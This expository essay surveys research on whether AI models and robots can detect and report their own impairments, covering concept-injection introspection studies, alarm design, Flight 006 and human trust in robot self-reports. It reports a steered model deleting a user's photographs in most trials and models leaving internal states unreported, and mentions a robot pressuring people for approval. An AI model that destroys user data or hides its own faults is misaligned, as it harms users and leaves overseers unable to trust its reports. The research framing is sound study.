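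Claude Opus 4.1, a model from 2025, detected and named the injected concept in about 20 percent of trials with the best injection layer and strength. It raised no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. Lindsey also injected concepts while asking unrelated questions whose correct answer was no, and found no increase in yes answers.

The effect of injection strength supports the sceptic. Weak injections usually went undetected, and reports were most accurate at moderate strengths. At high strengths the injected concept took over the answer, a condition Lindsey calls "brain damage". For instance, when "vegetables" was injected, the model wrote that fruits and vegetables were good for it instead of answering the question. Stronger injections often produced garbled text. The largest disturbances therefore prevented the model from reporting them, though anyone reading the garbled text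 would know something was wrong.

Two further results are discouraging for fault reporting. When Lindsey asked the model only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, its answers suggested awareness of the injection in just 2 of 50 trials. The model also detected only 9 of 100 random vectors, which represent no particular concept, even though Lindsey injected them at four times the strength used for most concepts. A hardware fault is probably more like a random vector than like the concept of dust, and it comes without a prompt explaining what to look for.

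### The bias towards yes

Yes-or-no questions can be misleading. In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. After correcting for the model's usual preference for "no", they measured up to 97.3 percent accuracy in detecting injections. They then injected the same vectors while asking control questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. At the setting with the highest accuracy, the vectors shifted the model's answer towards yes by 3.19 units in the detection task and by 3.22 in the control. The two shifts were almost identical in all 40 settings, with a correlation of 0.999. The apparent detection was therefore just a general bias towards yes.

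This doesn't refute Lindsey's result, because Lindsey's control found no such bias in Opus 4.1. But researchers should run the same control on any other model before counting its "yes" as detection.

Hahami and colleagues then designed a task in which the bias couldn't help. They injected a vector into one of ten sentences and asked the model which one. Llama chose correctly up to 88 percent of the time, against 10 percent by chance. When they injected vectors of different strengths into two sentences, it picked the stronger one up to 83 percent of the time, against 50 percent by chance. Llama beat chance on both tasks only when the vectors were injected into early layers.

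Locating a disturbance may require less than it seems to, because the architecture alone carries a trace of the disturbance forward to the point where the model answers. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, repeated the task with nine sentences and OLMo 3, a 32-billion-parameter model whose developers have published its weights from many stages of training. Before any training, a probe could identify the altered sentence 37 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent by chance.

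Early in training, the probe reached 98.3 percent while the model's own answers were still at chance. By the end of its basic training, the model answered correctly 89.6 percent of the time, but only 37.7 percent when the team injected at layer 6 instead of the first layer. A single bad score therefore doesn't prove that a model lacks the ability. Because the trace needed for this task is so easy to read, a good score also doesn't show that the model can report anything else about its internal workings.

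In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) tested eight open models with up to 15 billion parameters, using stricter controls. In sham runs, the model was not altered. Other runs used random disturbances meant to disrupt the output as much as the real alteration did, so that a model would get no credit for noticing general damage. A separate, unaltered copy answered the questions from the visible text alone, to show how much an outside reader could infer.

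When asked whether their computation had changed, the models did no better than guessing. Over 11,216 pairs of trials, the probability that a model rated an altered run as more likely altered than a sham run was 0.5007, and guessing would give 0.5. A model that Ferrara had trained for the task identified all 100 altered runs and all 100 shams, so the test could detect the ability where it existed. The information was also present in models without this training, and probes recovered it with 75 and 95.8 percent accuracy in the two models tested.

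One model, Qwen2.5-7B, gave the same yes-or-no answer in every usable trial, but its stated confidence was lower when its activations had been altered. Confidence alone distinguished altered runs from sham runs with a score of 0.647. That is too weak for an alarm, but it suggests that a numerical confidence rating can carry information that the yes-or-no answer lacks.

Ferrara acknowledges that the random disturbances properly matched the real ones in only one of the eight models. This matters little for a negative result, because the control exists to rule out false successes. The conflict with the 88 percent result in Llama is harder to explain, though layer depth may be part of the reason. Ferrara's broadest set of tests altered layers 8 to 31, and Hahami and colleagues found hardly any ability beyond layer 8.

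### The parts that produce the report

In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (September 2026), Zou, Sun and colleagues traced how some models produce these answers. They gave three models a prompt with ten labelled words and injected a vector into one of the words or into none. The model had to name the affected word's label or answer "none". On average, the models found the right word in 44 to 66 percent of altered prompts and correctly answered "none" in 63 to 89 percent of unaltered ones. These figures are favourable because the team had selected the concepts and injection settings that worked best. Results also depended on the labels. When the labels were digits in shuffled order, Llama answered "none" to only 13 percent of unaltered prompts and gave false alarms on the rest.

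The researchers focused on attention heads, the components that carry information from one word's position to another. In each model they found 32 "gate heads", about 3 to 4 percent of the total, that influence whether the model reports a disturbance. One or two other heads, which they called "router heads", help determine which word the model names.

Researchers tested these roles by swapping the heads' outputs between runs. When the gate heads received outputs from an unaltered run, the models answered "none" far more often, even if the router heads still had the disturbance's location. When the gate and router outputs came from runs with injections at different words, the models named the router's word in about 38 to 40 percent of trials and the gate's word in 3 to 5 percent.

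This makes the second premise more concrete, because damage to a few dozen gate heads could stop a model from reporting a disturbance while leaving the information about it in place. That would resemble anosognosia more closely than the compression results do. Izawa and colleagues suggest that language models probably never developed the monitoring circuits that patients lose, but Zou and colleagues' experiment suggests that some models have a narrow monitoring circuit, at least for injected concepts. Zou and colleagues swapped activations rather than damaging parameters, so the effect of real damage to these heads is still a guess.

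### Unreported "pain" states

A disturbance can change what a model does without appearing in the model's reports. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, Ferrara (2026) tested this with a "pain" vector that other researchers had derived by comparing descriptions of pain with descriptions of fear, sadness and other unpleasant states. The name comes from the descriptions of pain and does not imply that a model feels anything.

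The pain vector clearly affected behaviour. When Qwen2.5-32B had to choose between deleting a user's photographs and switching on a desk lamp, it deleted the photographs in 80 to 83 percent of trials with the pain vector and 16 to 29 percent with a sadness vector. But when Ferrara added the pain vector during ordinary tasks and then asked what had changed, the model did not name pain in any of 2,880 trials. A probe could distinguish pain from sadness with 98 to 100 percent accuracy as the models began their reports. After training, the smaller models correctly named the injected state in all the test tasks, so they already had the information and needed only training to report it.

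In most of these tests the vector was no longer active when the model wrote its report, so Ferrara repeated them with the vector active throughout the question and the answer. At about the strength used in the original research, the models named pain in at most 1.9 percent of trials.

At a higher strength, Llama named pain in 37.8 percent of its reports, but it also found pain in 38.3 percent of neutral passages written by someone else. The vector was affecting everything the model wrote, so the word "pain" was no evidence that it had recognised its own condition. An impaired system can thus complain because of its impairment without having detected it.

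An unaltered copy of the model detected the altered state better than the altered model did. When it judged the altered answers as somebody else's writing, it identified pain in 15 to 79 percent of them at the higher strength, depending on the model. The altered models had not reported the state themselves in those answers. This check works only if the impairment shows in the text, and compression hardly showed.

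### Brief disturbances and lasting impairments

In most of these experiments the change was brief or affected only part of the text, whereas compression is permanent and affects all of it. When Llama picks out the altered sentence, the other nine serve as an unaltered baseline. A compressed model processes every sentence with the same altered parameters, so none of them stands out. Similarly, a lidar that has had reduced range since the robot started up doesn't leave the obvious gap in its data that a one-second outage would.

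Success at locating an injection is therefore poor evidence that a model would report a lasting impairment, and failure to report compression doesn't show that a model would miss a sudden change. The injection experiments do establish that an internal disturbance can influence a report without first appearing in the text. The compression study suggests that a model trained to report injections would probably fail to report kinds of disturbance that the training left out.

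Two lines of work fall in between. In Ferrara's tests with the pain vector active throughout the conversation, the models still rarely named it. Rubin and colleagues also cite research in which models learned during training to locate random noise and dropout, a technique that switches off randomly chosen activations. Noise and dropout resemble hardware damage more than an injected concept does, but locating them again means comparing one part of the text with the rest.

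An operator needs to know whether a system now fails more often, and none of these experiments quite tested whether the system can tell. Izawa and colleagues asked models how many bits their parameters had, but a model could get that wrong and still detect that it now fails more questions. A more useful test would compare the model's own estimates of its chance of answering each question correctly with its actual scores, both before and after compression.

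An outside tester who has questions with known answers and the healthy version's score can measure the loss without asking the model about itself. On 100 MMLU-Pro questions, the original Qwen3-32B should get about 69 right and the worst 4-bit version about 26, a difference far too large to be chance. Smaller losses take many more questions to detect. Qwen3-8B lost 1.3 points on average at 4 bits, and the tester would need about 5,600 questions for an expected drop of that size to equal two standard deviations. Even then, a healthy model's score would differ from its usual value by that much about one time in 20.

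## When to report and what to say

A tester who measures a drop in a model's score still has to decide whether to tell anyone. Designers of robots and vehicles make that decision in advance, when they program which findings produce a message and what it contains.

Take the delivery van whose front lidar now reaches 20 metres instead of 40. Its software could express this one fault in four ways.

| Form | What the van produces |
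|---|---|
| Log entry | "14:02:11, front lidar, range 20.3 m, nominal 40 m", stored in a file |
| Alarm | A tone and an amber light in the control room, labelled "front lidar" |
| Request for help | "Send a driver to Mill Street" |
| Report | "Front lidar range has halved to 20 metres. The van can't stop safely above 39 km/h and is staying below that. It needs a route without fast roads before it leaves at 15:00." |

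A log entry doesn't interrupt anyone, so it is a good place for details that a mechanic will want later. An alarm gets the dispatcher's attention, but she has to work out what it means for the afternoon's deliveries. A request for help specifies an action but may not reveal an impairment, since a healthy van stuck behind a fallen tree could send the same request. A report is a message from the system about its own condition, addressed to someone who can act on it. These forms can be combined, as when a tone draws attention to a report that ends with a request.

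### Why reporting everything fails

If a missed fault could kill someone, it is tempting to have the system send a message about every suspicion. Suppose a fault is present in 1 of every 1,000 checks, and the detector catches 99 percent of faults but also gives a false alarm in 1 percent of healthy checks. In 100,000 checks there are 100 faults, of which it catches 99. The other 99,900 checks produce 999 false alarms. Only 99 of the 1,098 alarms are real, or about 9 percent. As a formula,

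P(fault | alarm) = (0.99 × 0.001) / (0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.999) ≈ 0.09.

A detector that caught every fault would barely raise the share of alarms that are real, because most alarms come from checks made when nothing is wrong. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1 percent to 0.1 percent.

Hospital staff who hear too many alarms that need no action respond more slowly, turn down the volume or switch alarms off. This is called alarm fatigue. In 2014, Barbara Drew and colleagues at the University of California, San Francisco, published a count of alarms from five intensive care units with 77 beds. The monitors produced more than 2.5 million alarms in 31 days. Most were silent, but 187 per bed per day were audible. The team checked 12,671 alarms that signalled abnormal heart rhythms and found that 89 percent were false. Almost a third of all the alarms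 were for problems with the monitoring equipment, such as a loose electrode.

James Bliss, Richard Gilson and John Deaton tested in 1995 how people respond to alarms of varying reliability. About nine in ten participants matched their response rate to the share of alarms that were true. If dispatchers did the same with the van's detector, they would respond to about 9 percent of its alarms. Because they can't tell true alarms from false ones, they would act on only about 9 of the 99 faults it detected. This figure is an extrapolation, since the alarms in the experiment were more reliable than the van's, but it shows how a very sensitive detector could lead to very few repairs.

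The software can also report how likely an alarm is to be correct. Suppose the detector gives a strong signal for 80 of the 100 faults and for 0.05 percent of healthy checks. The software can then divide the same 1,098 alarms into two grades by signal strength.

| Message | Real faults | False alarms | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Fault likely" | 80 | 50 | 62% |
| "Fault possible" | 19 | 949 | 2% |

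With the same detector, dispatchers who matched their responses to these shares would act on about 50 real faults instead of 9. If the software sent the "possible" alarms only to a log, almost nothing would change.

Robert Sorkin, Barry Kantowitz and Susan Kantowitz tested graded alarms in 1988. Their participants performed a tracking task while judging whether sets of numbers contained a signal. A simulated monitoring system indicated how likely a signal was, by colour or by synthetic speech. The graded alerts helped participants divide their attention between the two tasks and did not necessarily add to their mental load. Norman cites this work in *The "Problem" of Automation* (1989) when he criticises equipment in which every instrument has a single threshold and its own buzzer. The benefit depends on the stated likelihood being accurate, which is harder to ensure in an ageing vehicle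 than in a laboratory.

### The reporting rule

A simple rule is to report when

*p* × *L* > *C*,

where *p* is the probability of an impairment, *L* is the loss that a report would avert, and *C* is the cost of the interruption. Suppose each message costs the company 20 minutes of work. If 9 percent of the messages are real, a message is worth sending only if a true one averts a loss worth more than about 220 minutes. For "fault likely" about 32 minutes is enough, and for "fault possible" it takes about 17 hours.

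The probability *p* that an alarm is real depends on how common the fault is, which nobody knows for a new kind of machine. If half of a detector's alarms are real when the fault is present in 1 of 100 checks, only about 1 percent will be real when it is present in 1 of 10,000. The fault rate also changes as a fleet ages. If the fault affects the software that calculates *p*, the estimate may be worthless.

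The loss a report would avert can be much smaller than the loss the fault could cause. If nobody can act in time, *L* is zero however dangerous the fault is. If the van has already slowed to a safe speed, a report prevents no collision today, but it may still prevent late deliveries or get the lidar repaired before a second fault makes the van unsafe at any speed. Designers have little data to put a number on these benefits.

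Very large losses cause a different problem. Suppose an interruption costs $20 and the company values preventing a death at $10 million. The rule then requires a message whenever the probability that it would save a life exceeds 1 in 500,000, and the control room would receive far too many messages.

The flood shows that $20 is too low a value for *C*. Each false alarm takes up the dispatcher's time and makes her less likely to act on the next one. How much less depends on how many other messages she gets, which is information a single van doesn't have. The control room could instead set a limit of, say, ten interruptions a day for the whole fleet and rank the messages by *p* × *L*. Messages that can wait could go into a daily summary, where *C* is lower.

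### Flight 006 and silent compensation

A system that reports too little can hide a problem until people have almost no time to deal with it. On 19 February 1985, China Airlines Flight 006 was flying from Taipei to Los Angeles with 274 people on board. The Boeing 747SP was at 41,000 feet with its autopilot engaged when the outer engine on the right wing lost power.

The thrust from the other engines pulled the aircraft to the right. Pilots normally counter this with the rudder, but the autopilot could use only the ailerons and spoilers on the wings. It moved these by turning the control wheel left by no more than 22.9 degrees. The National Transportation Safety Board's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986) reconstructs what happened from the flight recorder.

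| Time | Control wheel | Bank of the aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| 10:12:40 | 7° left | about 3° left |
| 10:13:10 | about 20° left | about 3° left |
| 10:13:43 | 22.9° left, the autopilot's limit | about 3° left |
| 10:13:58 | at or near the limit | level |
| 10:14:33 | about 22° left | 23° right |
| 10:14:50 | about 20° left | 64° right |

For the first minute, the aircraft's bank hardly changed while the autopilot used up its remaining control. Once the autopilot had none left, the aircraft slowly rolled to the right as it lost speed.

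The crew knew that the engine had flamed out. The flight engineer had told the captain and was going through his checklist, while the first officer was asking air traffic control for a lower altitude. The captain was concentrating on the falling airspeed. He disengaged the autopilot to push the nose down faster, probably just after 10:14:50, when the recorder shows the wheel returning to the centre. The aircraft rolled onto its back and dived into cloud. The captain regained control at about 9,500 feet, after the aircraft came out of the cloud and he could see the horizon. The dive had torn off large parts of the horizontal stabilisers, and two people had serious injuries.

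The board found that the probable cause was the captain's preoccupation with the engine and his failure to monitor the flight instruments. It also listed his over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor. He had not used the rudder before he lost control.

In a 1990 Royal Society paper, the cognitive scientist Norman instead blames the design, arguing that automation causes trouble when it is powerful enough to take over a task but gives too little feedback about how the task is going. The autopilot silently turned the wheel further and further. If the captain had handed the controls to the first officer, Norman suggests, the first officer would probably have said something like "I seem to be correcting this thing more and more".

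Norman's account suggests that the crew ran out of time to find the cause. The accident report differs slightly. The crew had already identified engine 4 as the failed engine, so a warning about it would have given them no new information, but they did not know how little control the autopilot had left. A message when the wheel reached 20 degrees, or 87 percent of the limit, would have come 33 seconds before the autopilot had no control left and 100 seconds before the bank reached 64 degrees.

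A busy crew might not have acted on a report from the autopilot. The wheel turned in front of them, so the information was already available to them, and the captain should have been watching his instruments. But failed engines will always distract pilots, and the board's finding does little to help designers improve the next autopilot.

Another of Norman's examples, from 1987, ended better. An autopilot had been compensating for a growing fuel imbalance. The flight engineer noticed that one tank's level was falling when it shouldn't have been, and told the captain. The captain then saw that the control wheel was turned to the right, and the crew found a large fuel leak. The flight engineer didn't know what was wrong when he spoke up, so a report can be useful before anyone has a diagnosis.

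Norman wants continual feedback but admits that nobody yet knows how to provide it well. Continual comments could also add to alarm fatigue. An experienced first officer leaves out what the captain already knows, but software that commented on every correction would mostly be reporting gusts of wind. However, some signs of compensation can be detected without guessing at a hidden fault. The autopilot has exact values for the wheel angle and its own limit, so software could send a message whenever the angle stays above, say, two-thirds of the limit for ten seconds.

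### What a useful report contains

A report should cover what changed, what the system can no longer do, how sure it is, what it will do next, and what it needs and by when. The table applies this to the van and to a message that Flight 006's autopilot might have sent at 10:13:10.

| | Delivery van | Flight 006 |
|---|---|---|
| What changed | Front lidar range fell from 40 to 20 metres | The wheel went from 7° to 20° left in 30 seconds |
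| What the system can no longer do | Stop safely above 39 km/h | Correct by more than another 2.9° |
| How sure it is | About 6 in 10 such warnings prove right | Wheel angle certain, time left uncertain |
| What it will do next | Stay below 39 km/h | Turn the wheel to 22.9°, then stop adding correction |
| What it needs, and by when | A route without fast roads, before 15:00 | Left rudder, within seconds |

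The deadline is often the hardest part to get right. In the 30 seconds before 10:13:10, the wheel had turned by 13 degrees. At that rate, the autopilot would have used up the last 2.9 degrees in about 7 seconds, but it took 33. An early deadline is usually the safer mistake, but people will learn to ignore a system's deadlines if they regularly pass without consequence.

The report should state the system's next step, because people who don't know it may work against it. A dispatcher who doesn't know that the van is about to pull over might send it a new route. For a handover, the report should also list what will stop when a person takes control. When the captain disengaged the autopilot, he also removed the correction that was still keeping the aircraft from rolling faster, and the wheel went from 20 degrees to the centre within about four seconds.

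The van's report at the start of this section is 33 words long and takes a dispatcher roughly ten seconds to read. That is fine when the van leaves in an hour, but a pilot with seconds to act needs the instruction "left rudder" first and the rest on a display.

### The emissions warning lamp

The law requires some reports, such as the "check engine" light, which all new cars in the United States have had to carry since the 1996 model year as part of their onboard diagnostics. For many parts of the emissions system, the light must come on when a malfunction could push emissions above a set multiple of the legal limit, often 1.5 times. The trigger for those parts is a loss of performance measured against a specification, so a catalytic converter can wear a little without turning on the light. For many simpler electrical parts, the car only checks whether they work.

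For most of these faults, the car doesn't light the lamp at the first detection. The software stores a provisional fault code and checks for the fault again on the next trip. With the detector from the earlier example, a second detection would raise the probability of a real fault from 9 to 91 percent if errors on the two trips were independent. The software would still catch 98 percent of faults, though a day or so later. The gain is smaller if something like a cold week causes errors on both trips.

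A severe misfire sends unburned fuel into the catalytic converter and can destroy it within minutes, so the lamp flashes straight away. A steady light means "get this checked", and a flashing one means "ease off now".

The lamp gives the driver little information. It shows the same steady light for a loose fuel cap and a worn-out converter, and it doesn't indicate what the car can no longer do. The stored code has more detail, but it is meant for a mechanic with a code reader. The reporting rule also helps explain why a law is needed. Much of the loss from a faulty converter falls on other people, who breathe the exhaust, while the driver bears the interruption and the repair bill, so a carmaker that counted only its customer's losses might never light the lamp.

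### Takeover requests

An automated car that reaches its limits may ask the person in the driver's seat to take over. If nobody does, the car has to bring itself to a stable stop, which engineers call a minimal risk condition. The right stop depends on the fault. The British standards body BSI gives two examples in its vocabulary entry *Minimal risk condition*. A car on a highway with a minor sensor fault might pull onto the hard shoulder, brake gently and switch on its hazard lights. A slow urban shuttle with a damaged forward lidar might stop immediately.

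Under UN Regulation No. 157, which has covered automated lane-keeping systems since 2021, if the driver doesn't respond to a request to take over, the car must make the request more insistent within 4 seconds. It must wait at least 10 seconds after the request before starting an emergency stop, but after a severe failure it may start immediately. It should normally brake at no more than 4 m/s² during the stop.

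These timings assume that the impaired car can still drive. At 130 km/h, the highest speed the regulation allows, a car travels about 360 metres in 10 seconds and another 160 while braking at 4 m/s². It therefore has to steer itself for more than half a kilometre after requesting help. If it waits to request help until it can no longer detect the road, the request comes too late, just as it was too late for Flight 006's crew to learn about the wheel when the autopilot reached its limit.

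On 24 June 2026, a UN forum voted for broader rules, the first global regulations on fully automated driving. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that the forum passed identical rules under two international agreements, and that they don't cover driver-assistance systems. The rules are not yet in force. According to a notice from the United Nations (2026) dated 30 July, the version under the 1958 agreement, draft Regulation No. 185, will count as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of the member parties object. It would take effect the same day, in late January 2027 at the earliest. The United States, Canada and China voted under the 1998 agreement, and NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each country then decides how much of the regulation to put into its own law.

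The new rules rely less on fixed tests. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes a "safety case", in which the manufacturer must provide evidence that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by a company that sells vehicle security software, distinguishes systems that rely on a "fallback user" to take over on request from those that must operate without one. A system with a fallback user has to check that this person is ready before it hands over control.

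A car of either kind should aim to stop in a safe place, according to SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026). The engineering standards body proposed this to correct draft guidance that had suggested a lower standard for one kind. The rules now call the result a "mitigated" risk condition. They specify when a car has to reach it but not how, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*. The car should end up stationary with its parking brake on, whether on the shoulder, in a parking space or in its own lane.

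This leaves a gap in what manufacturers have to report afterwards. SAE's *ADS* (2026), another proposal on the guidance, points out that manufacturers must report a car's failure to reach the condition, but not that it reached the condition in an unsafe place. A car that stopped in a live lane just beyond a bend would have met the condition, so this particular rule would not require a report.

The person in the seat is the other weak point. California DMV's *Proposed Regulatory Text Article 3.8* (2025) defines a fallback-ready user as someone receptive both to a request to intervene and to evident failures in the vehicle. The person might therefore have to notice a failure such as a burst tyre without any message from the car. In a later essay, Norman argues that requiring a standby driver sounds sensible but isn't, because people become complacent when they supervise automation that nearly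 always works.

People can also be slow to recognise that someone isn't responding. In 1979, a commuter aircraft crashed on Cape Cod after its captain became incapacitated during the approach. The first officer didn't notice, partly because this captain rarely answered callouts. Norman quotes a United Airlines simulator study in which captains pretended to be incapacitated, and the other pilot took between 30 seconds and 4 minutes to recognise the problem and correct the situation. A quarter of the simulated aircraft hit the ground. An automated car with a fixed time limit avoids part of this problem because it can begin to stop after ten seconds without a response, without determining whether the driver is asleep, ill or just reading.

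## How people respond when a robot reports its limits

A report only helps if people act on it sensibly. A driver can ignore a takeover request, and a dispatcher who reads that her van can't stop safely above 39 km/h can still send it down a fast road. Researchers have tested how people respond by recording how much control they leave to a robot and by asking how much they trust it, and these two measures often give different results.

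### Calibrated reliance

Reliance is calibrated when people depend on a system as much as its actual reliability warrants. Letting a robot with a weak lidar cross a busy road alone is over-reliance, and steering a healthy robot by hand all day is under-reliance. Most of these experiments measure trust as an attitude that people report on a questionnaire, and an accurate report from the robot can lower that trust while still improving the outcome.

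Suppose the dispatcher can steer the delivery robot across a road by remote control, which takes her five minutes, or let it cross alone. If it gets stuck, she needs 50 minutes to recover it. If *p* is the probability of a trouble-free crossing, letting the robot cross alone takes her (1 − *p*) × 50 minutes on average, which is less than five minutes only if *p* is above 0.9. Say she believes *p* is 0.97, and a report correctly lowers her estimate to 0.8. She now trusts the robot less, and steering it herself saves her five minutes per crossing on average. A report that lowers her estimate from 0.99 to 0.95 should also reduce her trust a little, but she should still let the robot cross alone.

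We cannot judge people's calibration only by how often they rely on a robot. Suppose the robot could complete seven of its next ten crossings without help. If the dispatcher picks seven at random to leave to the robot, about two of them will go wrong. If the robot reported with perfect accuracy before each crossing whether it could complete it, she could leave it the seven that will go well, while relying on it just as often.

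In 2013, Tove Helldin and colleagues tested 59 Swedish drivers in a simulated automated car in snow, and gave one group a continuous display of the uncertainty in the car's ability to drive itself. Drivers with the display trusted the car less but relied on it better. On average, they took control faster when they needed to. They also spent more time looking away from the road, which suggests that they used the display to decide when to pay attention.

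### Sharing control of a robot among craters

Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022), in *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, tested forecasts that a robot gives before a task. They asked 155 paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to get a simulated robot to a goal on a grid about 30 squares long and 7 wide. The map showed only the squares near the robot and those it had already explored. Obstacles blocked the way, debris threw the robot onto a random neighbouring square if it was driving itself, and a crater ended the task in failure. Participants could steer the robot, let it drive itself, switch between the two at any time, or abort.

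In some tasks, a sentence above the map gave the robot's confidence of reaching the goal, on a five-step scale from "very bad" to "very good". For one group of participants, the software based this forecast on 100 simulated trips. For the other group, it picked a step at random, to imitate a robot that is poor at assessing itself. Everyone also did a set of tasks without forecasts. In each group, some participants had a robot that drove well, and others had one that made about half its moves at random. Nobody told the participants which robot or which kind of forecast they had.

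The payment scheme gave participants a reason to rely on the robot only when it was likely to succeed. Each task began with five bonus points. Participants lost all five if the task failed, three if they aborted it, and a tenth of a point for every manual move. Letting the robot drive all the way therefore earned 5 × *p* points on average, where *p* was the robot's chance of success. Aborting earned two points, so it earned more if *p* was below 0.4. Participants who steered by hand for 30 squares also lost three points, so this was no better than aborting. The best plan was often to let the robot drive and take over near danger.

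With computed forecasts, the robot failed significantly less often than with no forecast. Participants also aborted more often, so part of the improvement may come from people giving up on hard tasks rather than completing them. Aborting can still be the right decision in practice, because a robot that turns back before getting stuck in a crater can try again.

Conlon and colleagues call the effect moderate, reporting a Cramér's V (a measure of association that runs from 0 to 1) of 0.22. However, their chi-squared value of 19.8 over 904 tasks gives a V of about 0.15, which is rather small. The test also treats every task as independent, although each participant did several.

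Participants with computed forecasts rated the robot's capability and reliability slightly higher, but neither difference was statistically significant (p = 0.06 and p = 0.25). The analysis appears to count each questionnaire more than once, so the evidence for a rise in trust is weaker than these p-values indicate. Driving quality had a much larger effect. Participants whose robot drove well rated it about one standard deviation higher on both scales.

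The forecasts did change how participants shared control. Conlon and colleagues measured this with the control proportion,

(*R* − *P*) / (*R* + *P*),

where *R* is the number of moves the robot made by itself and *P* the number the participant made. It is 1 if the robot made every move and −1 if the participant did. With 24 robot moves and 6 manual ones, it is 0.6. Participants took over significantly more after "bad" and "very bad" forecasts than after "good" and "very good" ones, though some still let the robot drive after a bad forecast.

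Participants also tended to follow the forecasts when these were random. A false "very bad" on easy ground led them to steer unnecessarily, and after a false "very good" the robot could end up in a crater. Each participant saw only four forecasts, so they had little chance to learn that the forecasts were worthless. Operators who use a robot every day might learn this, but perhaps only after some expensive mistakes.

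Some participants in the experiment also had a robot much like one that doesn't detect its own impairment. It made half its moves at random, but according to the paper, the software still simulated a robot that drove well. The "computed" forecasts for these participants would therefore have been too optimistic. Conlon and colleagues don't report these participants' results separately. They also left the random forecasts out of their test of outcomes, so the experiment doesn't establish that accurate forecasts prevent more failures than inaccurate ones.

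### Other experiments with confidence reports

Israelsen and colleagues summarise an experiment in which 255 people, also from Mechanical Turk, supervised a simulated delivery vehicle that had to avoid a pursuer. Participants saw a map of each delivery and could only approve or cancel it. They earned money for successful deliveries, lost a lot if the pursuer caught the vehicle, and lost a little if they cancelled.

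Participants saw a report on the likely outcome, a report on the quality of the vehicle's planning method, both, or, in the control group, neither. Those who saw both completed significantly more deliveries on average than the other groups, and their trust was slightly higher. Israelsen and colleagues interpret the small rise in trust as a sign of calibration, since the task was difficult and the vehicle often failed. This is plausible, but the increase in successful deliveries is better evidence, because a small rise in trust could also mean that people hardly noticed the reports.

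They also cite a second 2022 study by Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, *I'm Confident This Will End Poorly*, which compared computed reports with random ones and had similar findings. The same researchers ran the crater experiment, and the two designs are very similar, so the second study may not be fully independent evidence. They also cite the 2024 trials with a real wheeled robot in support, although Conlon supervised the demonstrations.

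In the crater and delivery experiments, people got the report before the task. In 2013, Munjal Desai, Holly Yanco and colleagues studied feedback given during the task. Participants shared control with a real robot whose reliability the researchers deliberately lowered at certain points, and the researchers asked about trust repeatedly during each run and again afterwards. Early drops in reliability reduced trust during the run, but this loss did not show up in questionnaires at the end. Feedback about the robot's confidence changed how participants divided control between themselves and the robot, independently of how much they trusted it, so measuring only trust would not have revealed this effect.

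### Apologies and explanations after a failure

A robot apologises after a failure, too late to prevent it, so experiments on apologies and explanations mostly test whether the robot can repair people's trust, not whether a warning helps them avoid trouble. Restoring trust is desirable only if the robot is reliable enough to justify it. If a gripper motor is worn, the person should rely on the robot less, even if it apologises well.

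*Believing in BERT* (Hamacher, Bianchi-Berthouze and colleagues, 2016) analyses data from 21 people who each worked in person with three versions of BERT2, a humanoid robot that handed them polystyrene eggs for an omelette. Version A was silent and made no mistakes. Version B was also silent, but the researchers programmed it to drop an egg and then try a different way of handing it over. Version C also dropped an egg, but it could talk. It apologised, looked sad, and said it would try something different.

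Fifteen participants said they would give version C the job, even though it took about 50 percent longer. Six chose A, and nobody chose B. On a five-point scale, average trust was 2.57 for A, 2.00 for B and 2.66 for C. Participants trusted C significantly more than B, but not significantly more than A.

B and C dropped the same number of eggs and recovered in the same way, so better handling doesn't explain the extra trust in C. Some of that trust may still have been reasonable, because C asked whether people were ready before handing anything over. One participant said this ended the nervousness about when to hold out a hand. But the experiment can't separate the effect of the apology from the effects of the sad face, the questions or the ability to talk.

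At the end, version C asked whether it had got the job, which made several people uncomfortable. One participant said yes but then chose version A on the questionnaire. Another wrote "emotional blackmail" on his notepad. A manufacturer that collects feedback through an apologetic robot may therefore get more favorable answers than the robot's performance justifies.

Speech alone may protect people's trust in a faulty robot, even if what the robot says is unrelated to the fault. In *Using Speech to Reduce Loss of Trust in Humanoid Social Robots*, Krantz, Balkenius and Johansson (2022) showed 227 online participants videos of a humanoid robot called Epi. When someone held up an object, the robot either looked at it or, in the scripted faulty version, looked in a random direction. Participants rated their trust from 0 to 100 before and after the video.

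When the robot was silent, the faulty gaze lowered trust significantly compared with the normal gaze. When the robot recited facts about the object afterwards, trust did not differ significantly between the two gazes, although the robot never mentioned where it had looked. Krantz and colleagues suggest that speech makes a robot seem more intelligent. But the talking and silent robots appeared in separate experiments with different cover stories, and the participants' mean ages were 27 and 39. Participants in the talking experiment were also told they were comparing voices, which could have drawn their attention away from the gaze. If speech alone does reduce the loss of trust, a fair test of a robot that explains its fault needs a comparison robot that talks about something else.

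### How much trust an apology restores

Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, tracked people's trust in a robot through a success, a scripted failure and an apology. Thirty students each spent 90 to 120 minutes in a laboratory with a four-legged robot that had an arm, a screen and a speaker. The robot delivered foam bricks for a small wall in one task and counted the bricks left in storage in the other. It displayed a happy face when it succeeded, and when it failed it displayed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance. The table shows average trust on a scale from 0 to 100.

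| Task | Before meeting the robot | After success | After failure | After apology | After a pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivering bricks | 65.3 | 76.5 | 57.0 | 65.6 | 65.2 |
| Counting bricks | – | 74.2 | 54.1 | 61.8 | 61.0 |

In the delivery task, trust fell by 19.5 points after the failure and rose by 8.6 after the apology, recovering 44 percent of the loss. In the counting task, it recovered 38 percent. Everyone got the apology, so the experiment can't show how much trust would have returned without one, since annoyance may fade on its own after a few minutes.

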